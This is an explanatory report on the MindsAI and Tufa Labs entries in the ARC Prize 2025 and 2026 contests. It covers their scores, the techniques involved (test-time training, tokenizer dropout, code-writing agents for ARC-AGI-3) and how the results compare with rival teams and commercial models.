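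ARC Prize's 2025 competition page gives two scores for MindsAI, 15.42% and 12.64%, which come from different sets of hidden tasks. During the contest, teams saw their results on 120 semi-private tasks, and an undated copy of ARC Prize's running leaderboard lists "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs" at 15.42%. The organisers decided the final ranking on another 120 tasks, the private set, where the team scored 12.64%.

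| Team | Running leaderboard | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | not in the top five | 24.03% | $25,000 |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | $10,000 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | $5,000 |
| Lonnie | not in the top five | 6.67% | $5,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | $5,000 |

Giotto.ai led that copy of the leaderboard with 27.08% but isn't among the prize winners.

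Some drop between the two sets is normal. Teams can submit many versions and keep the one with the best running score, and that version may have been partly lucky. Chance also matters a good deal with so few tasks. If a solver has probability p of solving each task, the standard error of its score, a measure of how much luck typically moves it, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 120)

For p = 0.154 this is about 3.3 percentage points, and MindsAI's score fell by only 2.8 points. So the drop isn't good evidence that the team had tuned its system too closely to the running leaderboard. The 12.64% score is still the right figure for comparing teams, because the organisers used the same private tasks for everyone.

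NVARC's final score is equivalent to about 29 tasks, the ARChitects' to 20 and MindsAI's to 15. The five-task gap between second and third place could easily be luck, but NVARC's lead of about 14 tasks over MindsAI is much harder to explain that way.

### What was new in the system

ARC Prize (2025) describes the MindsAI entry as a "heavily engineered" pipeline for training at test time. It still briefly trained the model on each puzzle and combined answers from altered copies of the puzzle. MindsAI added tokenizer dropout and some new pre-training methods.

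A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens for a language model, often merging characters that occur together. In a grid where each digit stands for a colour, the row 0033300 might become the three tokens 00, 333 and 00. The model then has to learn that the middle token stands for three cells and the others for two. If the tokenizer always cuts the row the same way, the model can also become too dependent on that cut.

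Tokenizer dropout usually means skipping some of these merges at random. The same row might appear as 0, 0, 33, 3, 00 one time and as 00, 3, 33, 0, 0 another. The cells haven't changed, so the model has to learn a rule that works however the tokenizer splits the text. Like rotating the grids or shuffling their colours, this makes more practice material from the same few examples. A solver can also read a puzzle several times with different splits and count each answer as a vote.

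It is hard to say how much any of this helped. ARC Prize's summary doesn't explain the pre-training changes or give a score for the system with one part removed. Cole and Osman's paper came out five months before the contest ended and reports scores only on the first version of ARC, so it can't show how much the changes helped either.

The ARC models on Cole's Hugging Face account appear to be based on CodeT5, and he last updated them in the month the contest closed. If these are the contest models, the team had replaced LongT5 with a model designed for code, which would fit its earlier finding that training on code helped.

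### How rivals overtook the team

MindsAI slipped to third in 2025, but all of the top three used or built on test-time training, MindsAI's main idea. Chollet and colleagues credit the technique for the winning scores in both 2024 and 2025. NVIDIA calls it "essential for leading ARC-AGI performance" in its account of the NVARC entry.

NVARC started from the ARChitects' published 2024 system and put much of its effort into training data. It used language models to generate a large, varied collection of synthetic puzzles in stages, breaking the puzzles down into simpler concepts. It also added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. That network scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, not very far below MindsAI's whole pipeline.

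The ARChitects' 2024 model wrote a grid one token at a time. They replaced it with a masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks, fills them in and can revise its guesses. The new model was also built to account for the grid's two dimensions.

The ARChitects (2025) report that their late submission to the 2024 contest scored 56.5%, one point above MindsAI, but didn't count. This is further evidence that the two teams were about level in 2024.

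Systems outside the contest scored even higher but cost more. NVARC's answers cost about $0.20 per task. ARC Prize reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and that software by the company Poetiq, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at about $30 per task. Chollet and his colleagues concluded that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on the first two versions of ARC, but that matching human efficiency still required new ideas.

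### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. A player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A Tufa Labs entry called StochasticGoose won the organisers' preview contest in July and August 2025, scoring 12.58% and completing 18 levels. The runner-up scored 6.71% and completed 13. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists Dries Smit as lead developer and Jack Cole as "Adviser/Reviewer".

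In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), Smit explains the entry. He first looked for a way to reuse the test-time training that the lab had applied to ARC-AGI-2. But a new game lacks the solved examples that come with a grid puzzle. The player is rewarded only for finishing a level, and never returns to a finished level to practise it.

He settled for the simple assumption that an action is worth exploring if it changes the picture. There were more than 4,000 possible actions, mostly clicks on different cells, and many did nothing. StochasticGoose trained a network during play to predict which actions would have an effect, and concentrated on those. It had time for about 100,000 actions, so it had to start learning something useful within the first thousand or so.

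Smit had two weeks for the project and doesn't present it as a step towards general intelligence. He says it was "not at all" the kind of solution he thinks Chollet wanted. The organisers then made the approach much less useful. In the full version, a timer bar moves even when an action achieves nothing, so a change in the picture is no longer a reliable sign of progress. The scoring also compares the number of actions with a human baseline, and Smit says a player who needs two or three times as many scores close to zero. This brings the score nearer to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

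For the 2026 contest, Tufa Labs built a very different system called The Duck. It won first place in the contest's first milestone prize, a $37,500 award for open-source entries submitted by the end of June. ARC Prize (2026) explains how it works. A language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, receives the state of the game as Python variables. It reasons about them, writes and runs code, takes an action, looks at the result and starts again. It can view the board as an image or as a grid of characters, and zoom in on a region. When the record of the game gets too long, the system deletes the oldest messages.

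The Duck differs from MindsAI's earlier work in two ways. ARC Prize's description mentions no training during play, so the system seems to adapt through its notes and programs while the network stays fixed. It also relies on writing code, which Cole and Osman had found less accurate on the grid puzzles than producing the answer directly. Their result came from much smaller models on a different test, so the two findings don't really conflict. The lab still preferred to leave as much as possible to the model. It reported that hand-built tools made The Duck worse, and that better base models and the ability to see images made it better.

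### The December 2026 results

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and shared a $150,000 bonus pool. Faisal doesn't give Tufa's ARC-AGI-2 score, but second place puts it between 85% and the 91.25% scored by the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same score for Chen.

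ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from a contest best of 24% to above 90% in a year. Tufa's 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 is close to the scores of leading commercial models under the organisers' standard set-up (81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. The surrounding software therefore affects scores greatly, and these percentages alone can't rank the underlying models. In the July interview, one of the Tufa researchers agreed that a system could do very well on ARC-AGI-3 without being any closer to general intelligence.

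The available evidence doesn't justify crediting Cole with either 2026 result. The July interview lists the lab's ARC-AGI-3 team as Crouzier, Smit, Jeroen Cottaar, Stefano Viel and Michal Tesnar, without Cole or Osman. (The podcast, also known as MLST, discloses that Tufa Labs sponsors it.) The milestone announcement and Faisal's report credit the lab without naming its members. Cole might have worked on the ARC-AGI-2 entry, since he had helped build the 2025 one, but he might equally have moved to other research or left.

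Cole also doesn't appear to have stated his views in 2025 or 2026 on AI risk or how soon general intelligence might arrive. The June 2025 paper contains no forecast, and the forum profile in which he mentions AGI is undated.
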